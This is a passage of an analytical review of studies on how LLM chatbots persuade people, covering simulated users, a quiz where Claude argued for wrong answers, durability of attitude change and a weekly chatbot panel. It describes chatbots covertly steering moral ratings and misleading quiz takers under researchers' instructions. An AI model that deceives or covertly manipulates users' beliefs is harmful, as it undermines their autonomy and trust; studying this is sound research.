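Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person whose belief changes by a fixed rule. The person's beliefs form a Bayesian network, in which probabilities connect them. A message can change belief in a claim directly or by changing a supporting belief. In the network for the claim about social media, for example, one supporting belief is that constant scrolling shortens people's attention spans.

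An LLM first splits each message into at most five separate arguments. It gives each argument a score *p* for how far it helps the persuader's case (from 0 to 1) and a score *r* for its relevance to a particular belief (also from 0 to 1). A third number, φ, stands for rhetorical force, which is larger if the argument uses a style to which this simulated person is susceptible. The program then calculates

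*f* = *φr* / 3 and *u* = 2(*p* − 0.5)

Here *f* is the strength of the push and *u* is its direction, from −1 for an argument that hurts the persuader's case to 1 for one that helps it. The odds of a belief are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the persuader wants to raise a belief, a helpful argument multiplies the belief's odds by 1 + *fu*, and a harmful one divides them by 1 + *f*|*u*|.

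Take a simulated person who gives the claim a probability of 40 per cent, and four messages with one argument each. The odds start at 0.40/0.60 = 0.667. The first message multiplies them by 1.30, which gives 0.867, or a probability of 0.867/1.867 = 46.4 per cent. With invented scores, the whole path looks like this:

| Message | *f* | *u* | Odds multiplied by | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
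| A relevant statistic | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 46.4% |
| An example from a school | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 51.0% |
| A concession to the other side | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.91 | 48.6% |
| The claim, merely restated | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 49.8% |

An argument about a supporting belief usually changes the probability of the claim less than it changes the probability of that belief. Suppose the claim has a probability of 66 per cent if the belief about attention spans is true and 34 per cent if it is false. Raising the probability of that belief from 50 to 60 per cent then raises the probability of the claim only from 50 to 53.2 per cent (0.6 × 66 + 0.4 × 34).

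The equations have no term for boredom or growing resistance, so an argument that gets the same scores the fifth time moves the odds by the same factor as the first. The simulated person's own replies don't affect its beliefs either, whereas a real user might become more entrenched by arguing back.

GPT-5.4 rated the Bayesian model's behaviour about as human as real people's, but the model predicted people's final beliefs only slightly better than an ordinary LLM playing the part of a person. The ratings covered 50 conversations and used a scale from 0 to 100. The Bayesian model scored 81, real people 80, and the ordinary LLM 65. To test prediction, the researchers started each simulation from a real person's beliefs and compared the final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian model and 0.145 for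 the ordinary LLM.

### Ten questions with the same partner

Resistance to a speaker may take more than four messages to develop. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; earlier versions list Schoenegger as first author) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions, on general knowledge or on near-future events such as stock prices. Some took it alone, and the others chatted about all ten questions, one at a time, with the same partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had been assigned to argue for.

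Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question but fell by about 1 point per question, to about 4 on the tenth. Compliance with human persuaders stayed level. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the human persuaders of the first experiment and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead was gone by the end.

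Most of the decline came from questions on which the model argued for the wrong answer:

| Persuader | Change per question, arguing for the wrong answer | Change per question, arguing for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 points | −0.45 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek v3 | −1.29 points | −0.43 points (not significant) |
| Human persuaders | −0.03 points (not significant) | +0.24 points (not significant) |

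The small declines for correct answers might be real, since 0.45 points per question adds up to 4 points over the quiz. But they are much smaller than one would expect if people had simply listened to the chatbot less and less. Accuracy was 12 points higher than among people who took the quiz alone when Claude argued for the correct answer, and 15 points lower when it argued for the wrong one. Since these effects are close in size, listening less should have reduced compliance at fairly similar rates in both cases. People seem instead to have become better at spotting bad advice.

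### Learned suspicion and repetitive style

Liu and colleagues identified cases in which a quiz taker seemed to have noticed that the persuader was wrong, because they remained at least 80 per cent confident of the correct answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude was 60.5 per cent after such a case and 72.6 per cent otherwise. For DeepSeek, the figures were 57.4 and 67.0 per cent. Compliance with human persuaders barely differed (59.1 and 60.0 per cent).

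The result is decent evidence for learned suspicion because no such gap appeared with human persuaders. If people who saw through one false argument resisted later ones only because they knew more than others, the gap should have appeared there too. A stronger test would use the random assignment of deception. Some people happened to get several false arguments early in the quiz, and others got them late. If suspicion is learned, the first group should comply less on the questions that follow.

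Suspicion of AI in general doesn't seem to be the reason. About nine in ten people who chatted with an LLM recognised it as one, but half of those who chatted with a human also thought their partner was an AI. People who made this mistake complied as much as those who didn't, and their compliance didn't decline significantly when their partner argued for the wrong answer. These groups had only about 160 people each, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

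The evidence for repetitive style is weaker. The share of words that had already appeared in earlier messages grew for every persuader, but it grew no faster for the models than for humans (3.4 percentage points per question for Claude, 4.1 for humans). When Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical habits, it found an average of 5.3 per conversation for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans. But Claude also wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, so its habits had more chances to appear. And if an irritating style were the main cause, compliance should have dropped for correct answers too, because the chatbot presumably wrote in much the same style for correct and incorrect ones.

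Certainty is a more promising feature. Claude used more words like "absolutely" and "completely" than people did, and persuaders who used more of them got more compliance. In a mediation analysis, these words accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage. Sounding certain may backfire once a user knows that the speaker is wrong, which would fit the pattern of decline.

Emotional tone did not explain Claude's advantage. Persuaders who used more positive wording got more compliance (*p* = 0.02), but Claude's wording was no more positive than people's. The measure only distinguishes positive from negative words, so a frightening message and a dull complaint could get the same score.

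Because each question was new, the decline can't be due to the chatbot running out of facts, which could happen over many sessions on one issue. The way people treated the chatbot must have changed. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to politics. A quiz taker who knows that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* can catch a lie at once, but few arguments about a tax are so plainly false.

### When the user changes the chatbot

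Users can also influence the chatbot during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recruited 266 Americans and gave each a controversial topic, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated their topics for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side. In one of these groups, GPT-4o also received each user's personal details and written opinion. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. Afterwards, the users and GPT-4o rated the topic on a scale that the researchers converted to five points.

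Users' ratings changed by 0.87 points on average with the standard chatbot, 0.93 with the personalised one and 0.75 in the control group. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. However, the control group had also read an opposing argument, so the chatbots may still have persuaded some users. Jiang and colleagues ignored the direction of change, so a user who moved away from the chatbot's position counted the same as one who moved towards it.

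GPT-4o's rating changed more, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one. The average gap between user and chatbot shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7. In 133 of the 166 debates, the two ratings moved closer without crossing, and in 89 of these the chatbot's rating moved more than the user's. The chatbot's rating is the model's output when asked to rate the topic with the debate as context, not an opinion in the human sense. It still matters for persuasion, because a chatbot that has conceded the point no longer argues against it.

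Users perceived a narrowing of about 29 per cent of the scale's range, while the measured narrowing was about 44 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the movement of both users and the chatbot. The data hardly support this for users, whose movement differed by 0.06 points between the two versions, with standard errors of about 0.18. The difference was larger for the chatbot but could still be due to chance.

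GPT-4.1 then classified each turn by whether the speaker's stance had changed. Emotional appeals were the users' most common strategy, and the chatbot's stance shifted after 40 per cent of them. Personal stories were rarer but also effective. Users' stances shifted most often after the chatbot asked about organisations or sources (83 per cent of the time). That figure covers only the 73 users who changed their opinion in the end, so it leaves out any who were asked the same questions and kept theirs.

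As the debates went on, the rate of stance changes fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for users and 1.1 for the chatbot. This resembles the early movement in Moore and colleagues' data. However, only some debates lasted twenty turns or more, and people who argue that long may be more stubborn than those who stop after five.

Other chatbots keep their position when users disagree. MIT Sloan describes a study of employees at the Boston Consulting Group in which an LLM defended its original answer harder the more they challenged it. How much a user can change a chatbot's position must therefore depend on the model, the prompt and the task. Researchers studying persuasion who don't track the chatbot's stance may conclude that a user resisted when the chatbot had given in.

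### Arguing less with a machine

In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Tomaino describes experiments, run with Jung and published under the same title in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, that tested whether people argue differently with an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but an LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

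Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as fixed or said it couldn't truly hold an opinion. If Jiang and colleagues' results are typical, this belief is often wrong.

Because every participant got replies from an LLM, the difference in persuasion must come from what people believed about their partner. It is harder to establish whether arguing less caused the difference. People who find an argument convincing also have less to say against it, so the persuasion could have come first. A study could test this by telling some users that the chatbot can change its position and measuring whether they argue more and change their own views less.

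Related experiments have produced different results on whether people respond differently when they think a message comes from an AI. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found that people were more open to opposing policy positions when they believed an AI had presented them, according to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*. But Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs*, randomly introduced the same debunking chatbot as an AI or as a human expert and found no significant difference in how much it reduced belief.

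The findings may conflict because the studies compared the AI with different kinds of people. People might argue freely with another participant about when to exercise, but hold back with an expert on a factual question, much as they do with an AI. In Boissin and colleagues' study, people who thought they were talking to an AI did write slightly simpler and less varied messages, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, but this made no detectable difference to the outcome.

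If people argue less with an AI at first, this may not last. In the quiz, people became harder to mislead as they got to know the chatbot. A user who has once persuaded a chatbot may also start to think arguing is worthwhile.

### Simulated users

Long conversations with people are expensive, so some researchers replace the people with LLMs. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had one model, DeepSeek-v3.2, play users with invented personalities and also judge how much the persuader had influenced them. In six-turn debates, stronger persuader models kept gaining influence with each turn, while weaker ones levelled off earlier and sometimes repeated themselves.

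Researchers can use such simulations to study the persuader, testing ten models on the same simulated user to see which ones repeat arguments, lose track of the user's objections or fail to use what the user has told them. The simulations can't show that a real person would be more persuaded after six turns than after three. Han and colleagues checked theirs against real people, using five participants and 50 conversations. Persuasion scores with the real and simulated versions of the same person correlated at only 0.45, although the averages were similar (4.9 and 4.8 on a nine-point scale).

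Simulated users can also be persuaded by bad arguments. Moore and colleagues tested a "persuader" that only restated in every turn that the claim was true or false. Against ordinary LLM users, it ranked second of six, ahead of most of the leading models. In one debate about internet censorship, it moved the simulated user's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. Against the Bayesian model it came last, presumably because the model's equations give a bare assertion little rhetorical force.

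Simulated users may also change their beliefs at unrealistic points in a conversation. Bozdag (2026), in *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded*, reports that LLMs being persuaded shift more as the conversation goes on. In Moore and colleagues' study, the people whose beliefs shifted a lot did so early and then partly reverted. A persuader tuned on simulated users could therefore learn to keep pressing when real people begin to resist.

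## How long the effect of one conversation lasts, by type of argument

In Moore and colleagues' study, some people drifted back towards their old opinions before the conversation ended. Follow-up surveys measure how much of a change in opinion remains weeks later. Researchers who also assign the type of argument at random can test whether some types have longer-lasting effects than others. The few studies that have done this have not shown convincingly that any do.

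### Measuring decay

The usual measure is the retention ratio, the effect at follow-up divided by the effect right after the conversation, both measured against a control group.

The persuasive effect of a conversation doesn't seem to shrink by the same share every month. In the levers experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it fell to roughly 40 per cent of its original size after one month. If it kept fading at that rate, about 0.01 per cent would remain after ten months. In the debater experiments, however, 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. The two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but the gap is so large that the effect probably falls steeply at first and then levels off. This could happen if some people keep the new opinion for good while others soon return to the old one. A follow-up after one week is therefore weak evidence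 of how much will remain after a year.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people on whether talking with an AI makes people readier to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 scale points both right after the conversation and two weeks later. The experiment therefore detected no decay, but the effect could still have shrunk or grown by almost half, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −0.092 to 0.091.

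A shrinking gap between two effects is not enough to show that one kind of message fades faster, because the gap also narrows when both effects fade at the same rate. For example, effects of 20 and 10 points that each lose half end up at 10 and 5. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor at first corrected myths more successfully than a textbook did, but the difference was smaller two months later. One explanation in the paper is that the tutor's fluent answers persuaded people without making them think very deeply. Equal rates of fading are unlikely to fully explain the smaller difference, since the textbook's effect was fairly stable.

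### A conspiracy study with almost no decay

The best-known evidence of a lasting effect comes from a debunking study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The chatbot tried to refute the evidence that each participant gave for a conspiracy theory. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that talked about something else. Over the next two months, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points (95 per cent interval −2.24 to 2.31). Because this interval is narrow compared with the original effect, the study is much stronger evidence of durability than the humility experiment.

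These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed a correction. In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report that belief fell by about 20 per cent and that the effect remained two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

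Later trials extended the method to other beliefs. The Anti-Defamation League supported a trial on antisemitic conspiracy theories, and its *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes the reduction in belief as durable. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested two types of argument on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One chatbot tailored its information to each person's claim, and the other appealed to the person's values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them.

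Other effects fade much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute conversation with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans. A week later, most of the effect had gone, leaving about 0.15 SD.

Perhaps people continue to reject a factual claim once it has been refuted, but keep encountering reasons in everyday life to dislike the other party or return to an old opinion on taxes. However, these studies differ in topic, model and participants as well as in the kind of argument, so a test of argument types has to keep the topic the same.

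### Four types of argument over eighteen weeks

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, studied attitudes on whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Sheen recruited 667 Americans online and excluded 35 who typed gibberish or otherwise failed to engage. The remaining 632 rated their attitude from 1 to 9. The control group then wrote a paragraph about their opinion, while the others argued for about four minutes with GPT-3.5, which always supported legal kidney markets.

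Sheen randomly assigned one of four types of argument:

- **Utilitarian:** a legal market would increase the supply of kidneys and save lives.
- **Deontological** (based on rights and duties): people have a right to make decisions about their own bodies.
- **Emotional:** the user should picture the anguish of a family waiting for a transplant.
- **Narrative:** the chatbot told a story, for example about Leila, a woman with kidney failure in a mountain village, and continued it in each reply.

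Participants rated their attitude again right after the conversation and one, seven and eighteen weeks later. The table shows the average change from the first rating, divided by the SD of the changes. An asterisk marks a change with *p* below 0.05. Sheen gives no effect size for narrative arguments right after the conversation, but the test statistic implies 0.52.

| Type of argument | Right after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
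|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47* | 0.37* | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28* | 0.27* | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23* | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Narrative | 0.52* | 0.34* | 0.22* | 0.24 |

Sheen concludes that all four types of argument worked at first but only narrative arguments were still effective after seven weeks. The conclusion about seven weeks depends on the significance threshold, since the *p*-values by then were 0.045 for narrative arguments, 0.08 for utilitarian, 0.11 for emotional and 0.19 for deontological ones. The narrative effect was only 0.04 larger than the emotional one, with a standard error of about 0.15 for the difference. Even if no argument had any effect by then, four independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time.

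Sheen also tested directly whether attitudes had changed by different amounts in the five groups, including the control group. The test gave *p* = 0.77 at seven weeks and *p* = 0.45 at eighteen weeks. The thesis therefore provides no good evidence that stories outlast other arguments.

The ranking of argument types by the share of their initial effect they retained changed from one wave to the next, as one would expect if the differences were noise. At week seven, emotional arguments had kept the most, at 78 per cent, while narrative ones had kept 42 per cent. By week eighteen, emotional arguments were down to 30 per cent, and utilitarian ones had kept the most, at 53 per cent.

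Even taken together, the four types of argument may no longer have had an effect after eighteen weeks. By then, the average rating among people who had talked to the chatbot was 4.27, up from 3.95 before the conversation (*p* = 0.012). Sheen takes this as evidence of long-term change. In the control group, the average went from 3.61 to 3.57. The two changes differ by 0.36 points, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9 (*p* = 0.15). That interval includes both zero and the initial rise of just under 0.6 points, so the effect may have vanished by week eighteen or may not have shrunk at all. The comparison with the control group was significant after one week but not after seven (*p* = 0.20).

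A study needs about 390 people per type of argument at the follow-up to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two types. Sheen had 60 to 70 per type at eighteen weeks. If 45 per cent of participants drop out, as in Sheen, researchers would have to start with about 700 per type.

A second experiment used GPT-4o, added free trade as a topic, and tested two appeals to party loyalty instead of the four types of argument above. The chatbot explained either why people in the participant's own party support the policy or why people in the other party oppose it. Of 867 participants, 678 answered again a week later. Support had risen by 0.26 SD after own-party arguments and by 0.21 SD after other-party ones, where SD is the standard deviation of the changes in support. However, support also seems to have risen slightly in the control group, and the overall difference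 from that group was no longer significant (*p* = 0.10).

Sheen argues that conversation produces lasting change because it makes people process the arguments actively. The second experiment gives this idea only weak support. People who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their attitude slightly more (*r* = 0.12), but being persuaded may make a conversation more memorable. Attitude change was unrelated to how accurately people remembered an argument (*r* = −0.01), which resembles Cacioppo and Petty's finding that agreement did not depend on how many arguments people could recall.

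### Who comes back

Of the 632 people in Sheen's first experiment, 499 answered after one week, 449 after seven and 350 after eighteen. Dropout can make an effect look more durable than it is. Suppose a conversation moves 100 people by 10 points each, and 50 of them keep the whole change while the other 50 lose all of it. The true average at the follow-up is 5 points. If 45 of those who kept the change return, but only 25 of those who lost it, the measured average will be 6.4.

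Comparisons between argument types are also less reliable if people drop out of the groups at different rates. Judging by the group sizes in Sheen's tests, about 61 per cent of the control group answered at eighteen weeks, but only 46 per cent of those who had heard utilitarian arguments. Much of this difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason for caution about the utilitarian effect, which was the largest in that wave.

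Sheen writes that dropout was biased towards people who already favoured kidney markets, and concludes that the estimates are probably too low. That would follow if supporters were more likely to stay, because they had less room to move up the scale. But if they were more likely to leave, the people who remained had more room to move up, and the estimates could be too high.

One check is to assume that everyone who dropped out returned to their original opinion. When Costello and colleagues did this for the 14 per cent who missed the follow-up in their first experiment, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points. The same assumption would reduce the 0.32-point rise among Sheen's chatbot users at eighteen weeks to about 0.17, because about 54 per cent of them came back.

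Dropout was also high in Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments, where about 31 per cent of participants did not return. Return rates were similar for AI and human persuaders, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. The researchers therefore reweighted the answers and calculated bounds on how far dropout could have distorted the results, and the AI's advantage held up.

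### Remembered answers

People who remember an earlier rating may repeat it to appear consistent. This makes the effect look smaller than it is if they repeat their rating from before the conversation, and longer-lasting if they repeat the one from right afterwards.

In the third experiment of *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by not measuring attitudes to refugees before the conversation. They had 554 people in the UK talk to a chatbot. Some only discussed cats and dogs. With the others, the chatbot corrected misconceptions, interviewed them about their own values, invited empathy, or led them through a role-play as a refugee. Participants answered questions about their attitudes right after the conversation, and 521 answered again two weeks later. They could still remember their first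 answers, so the design removed only part of the problem.

Leaving out the first measurement made the third experiment's estimates less precise. An earlier UK experiment by the same team also had 554 participants but did ask about their attitudes beforehand. The standard error for the role-play's effect on support for refugees was 1.5 points in that experiment, compared with 3.1 points in the third. Halving a standard error normally takes four times as many people. The estimated effect right after the role-play was 9.7 points in the earlier experiment and 7.7 in the third, a difference well within chance. So there's no sign that asking beforehand distorted the result much, although a small distortion would have gone unnoticed.

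This study provides better evidence than Sheen's that the type of conversation matters at first. In the earlier UK experiment, the role-play increased support by 8.7 points more than correcting misconceptions did (*p* < 0.001 in a direct comparison). The role-play had twelve rounds and the other conversations had six, but its effect remained after the researchers adjusted for conversation length.

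The evidence on how long the effects last is much weaker. After two weeks, the role-play's effect on support for refugees was 5.9 points, down from 7.7, while its effect on support for refugee policies was 9.6 points, up from 7.6. Neither two-week effect was significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.12 and 0.07). The corresponding estimates for correcting misconceptions were 2.2 and 4.3 points. The standard errors, at 3 to 5 points, are too large to show whether the role-play's effects faded faster or more slowly than those of the other conversations.

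### Moral judgements that seemed to keep shifting

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report an effect that grew over the two weeks after the conversation. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who rated how immoral eight actions were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, participants talked aloud for five minutes with a chatbot that replied in writing, then rated the same action again.

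For four of the actions, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot would try to persuade them. They prompted it to act as an empathetic coach with a neutral position, and to use questions and comparisons without revealing which way it was arguing or asking anyone to change a rating.

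Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. That is possible, but a person can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test of awareness.

Forty-seven people rated the actions again after 14 to 16 days. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 right after it, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people with whom it had also argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Both averages moved further in the direction the chatbot had argued for between the conversation and the follow-up, but neither further change was significant, so both could be due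 to chance.

Teng and colleagues suggest that chatbots tailor their arguments better than people do, so the effect fades less. This might explain why an effect lasts, but not why it grows. The effect might have grown because participants kept thinking about the arguments. Or they might have remembered their first rating when they gave the second minutes later, but forgotten it by the follow-up, so that the full change appeared only after two weeks.

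Another likely cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to become less extreme when people are asked again, which might also explain the drift back in Moore and colleagues' study. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean moves them in the same direction. It would have little effect after five minutes, because people remember their answer, but could have much more after two weeks.

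The researchers checked for this drift using actions that participants had rated above 5 before discussing only neutral topics. These control ratings barely moved in the first five minutes but fell significantly over the next two weeks (*p* = 0.005). They also fell significantly more than the ratings the chatbot had already made more lenient (*p* = 0.033). Teng and colleagues see this as evidence that the chatbot's effect persisted independently of the drift. But if the control ratings were catching up with the persuaded ratings, the effect of arguing for leniency, measured against this control, shrank over the two weeks.

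## A four-week panel of weekly conversations with four models

Follow-up surveys measure how much of one conversation's effect lasts, but not what further conversations add. In Talk2AI, a four-week panel run by Carrillo and colleagues in spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each talked to one chatbot about one topic once a week. They answered five questions after each conversation, and the researchers looked for links between those answers, the participants' traits and the text of the conversations.

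The paper's title says that LLMs can persuade "only psychologically susceptible humans". In the data, people who trust LLMs more report being influenced more. That doesn't show that less trusting people were unaffected, and the data give no estimate of how far the chatbots changed anyone's opinion.

### The conversations

Each participant discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation, and kept the same topic and the same model for all four weeks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and one from the French company Mistral. With ten turns per session, the panel produced 3,080 conversations and 30,800 turns. (Carrillo and colleagues' figure of more than 60,000 turns counts each message and each reply separately.)

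It is unclear which Mistral model people talked to. The analysis lists Mistral 8b, which has about 8 billion parameters, but the dataset's documentation lists Mistral Large, which is many times bigger. This makes comparisons between Mistral and the other models hard to interpret, though it affects the combined results for all four models less.

The models also received instructions hidden from participants, including one to point out fallacies in the user's arguments in the first turn. None of the instructions gave the model a position to argue for. In one published exchange about health misinformation, the chatbot told the user that their points were valid, then added that social media and weak schooling were also to blame.

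A chatbot with no assigned position may just agree with the user. One participant wrote that rising CO₂ causes floods, droughts and disease, and that the world cannot wait any longer. An LLM is unlikely to dispute this. If such a participant is still fully convinced after four weeks, that is little evidence of resistance to persuasion, because the chatbot probably never argued for a different view.

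### The questions after each session

The wording of the five questions matters for what the results mean. In slightly shortened form, they were:

| Outcome | Question |
|---|---|
| Conviction | How convinced are you of your initial arguments, from 1 to 100? |
| Self-reported opinion change | How much has this conversation changed your opinion on the topic? |
| Perceived humanness | How much did it feel like talking with a human? |
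| Donation question | Of an imaginary €100, how much would you keep instead of giving it to an association that deals with the topic? |
| Written answer | What do you think about the topic now? (at least 50 words) |

The donation question is easy to misread, because a high answer means a small donation. Carrillo and colleagues call it "self-donation".

Participants answered these questions only after talking to the chatbot, so the panel has no measure of their conviction before the first conversation. Someone whose conviction fell from 95 to 75 in the first session and then stayed at 75 would look stable. That could be a serious gap, since in Moore and colleagues' study, the people who moved a lot did so mostly within the first few messages.

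One participant in the documentation rated the chatbot 25 for humanness and would have kept €93. Oddly, they were 100 per cent convinced of their initial arguments but put their opinion change at 50. Perhaps the conversation had strengthened their view, or taught them something that did not affect it. They may also have meant "not sure" by 50, since answers to all four numerical questions clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Their written answer reads like an encyclopaedia entry on climate change, with a bulleted list of causes, and may well have been pasted in.

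Carrillo and colleagues see no contradiction between stable conviction and reported change. They cite research on resistance to persuasion in which people's certainty and intentions shifted after a message but their attitudes did not. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that people can tell how much a conversation has changed them.

*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) gives good reasons to doubt that. The study tested ten pieces of political information on American survey respondents. Some respondents read the information and reported whether it made them more or less supportive of a politician or policy. In a separate randomised experiment, others rated their support either with or without having read it. Analysing Democrats and Republicans separately gave 20 comparisons, and in 12 of them the reported change was in the opposite direction from the experimental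 effect. A later *Errata* note corrected some details but left this count unchanged.

In one example, 87 per cent of Democrats said that a harassment accusation made them less likely to support a Republican legislator. In the experiment, the accusation had practically no effect on Democrats' support (0.02 points on a seven-point scale), because most of them already opposed him. Republicans' support fell by 2 points, although 57 per cent of them said the accusation made no difference. Graham and Coppock conclude that when people are asked how their opinion changed, they often answer with their current opinion.

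A participant in Talk2AI could similarly report a large change to say that the conversation was good. The problem may be smaller here than in American party politics. The conviction question also seems to have come first, and Graham and Coppock found that asking for people's current opinion first cut reports of change by 10 percentage points but did not remove the bias. They recommend asking people what their opinion is and then what it would have been without the information, which gave the wrong direction in only 3 of the 20 comparisons.

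### Answers that barely move

Carrillo and colleagues tracked week-to-week movement by sorting the numerical answers into five states: 10 or below, between 10 and 40, 40 to 60, between 60 and 90, and 90 or above. They chose a margin of 10 because the typical answer changed by about that much between sessions. Four sessions give three transitions per person, or 2,310 in total for each question.

They then shuffled the sequences at random, keeping each person's first state fixed, and compared the real transitions with the shuffled ones. For each transition they calculated

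*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is the real count, *μ* is the average count in the shuffled data and *σ* is its standard deviation. If 600 people-weeks went from the top state to the top state, compared with an average of 400 in the shuffled data and a standard deviation of 20, *z* would be 10. The researchers kept transitions with a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96.

People stayed in the same state more often than in the shuffled sequences, and they rarely jumped from one end of the scale to the other. Most who started out highly convinced remained so. Answers about opinion change were more varied, with many between 60 and 90, but few reached 90.

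This test shows that people's answers resemble their own earlier answers, which would be true of almost any question about attitudes, even without a chatbot conversation in between. A control group that answered the questions every week without the conversations would have shown how much change to expect. The states also miss some changes. A rise in conviction from 89 to 90 counts as a transition, but a fall from 89 to 61 does not.

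Carrillo and colleagues' chart for Claude has no arrows to or from the lower states of conviction, which they take as a sign that Claude influenced people less than Mistral or DeepSeek did. But the charts include only transitions that differ significantly from the shuffled data, so a missing arrow can mean that a transition happened about as often as in the shuffled data, or that there were too few cases to tell. The 25 possible transitions, four questions and four models make 400 tests, about 20 of which would be significant by chance.

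### Predicting the answers

The researchers next tried to predict each answer from the person's traits and the conversation. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the data and sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is over 50.

The forest started with 58 features. The researchers repeatedly trained it, removed the least useful feature, and sometimes restored one in case they had removed it too early. They then merged the five sets of features that predicted best. They measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and predicting each part with a forest trained on the other four.

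*R*², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, was 0.44 for perceived humanness, 0.34 for opinion change, 0.26 for conviction and 0.24 for the donation question. For opinion change, the forest was typically wrong by 25 points, only a modest improvement on the error of about 31 points from guessing the average for every participant.

To find out which features mattered, Carrillo and colleagues used SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A SHAP value is a feature's contribution to one prediction. Suppose a forest uses only trust and age, and predicts an opinion change of 40 for the average person. For a trusting 60-year-old, it predicts 60. Given only her trust, it would predict 52, and given only her age, 44.

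The contribution of trust depends on which feature is added first. Adding trust first raises the prediction by 12 points (from 40 to 52), while adding it after age raises it by 16 (from 44 to 60). Trust's SHAP value is the average of the two, 14. Age adds 4 points when added first and 8 when added after trust, so its SHAP value is 6. The two SHAP values sum to 20, the difference between this woman's prediction and the average person's.

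Trust in LLMs had the largest positive effect on the forest's predictions of both opinion change and perceived humanness. Age was important for every outcome except opinion change. Older people reported more conviction and found the chatbot more human. People who scored higher on openness were more convinced of their initial arguments. Text measures, such as the emotional wording of the chatbot's messages, mattered less than traits.

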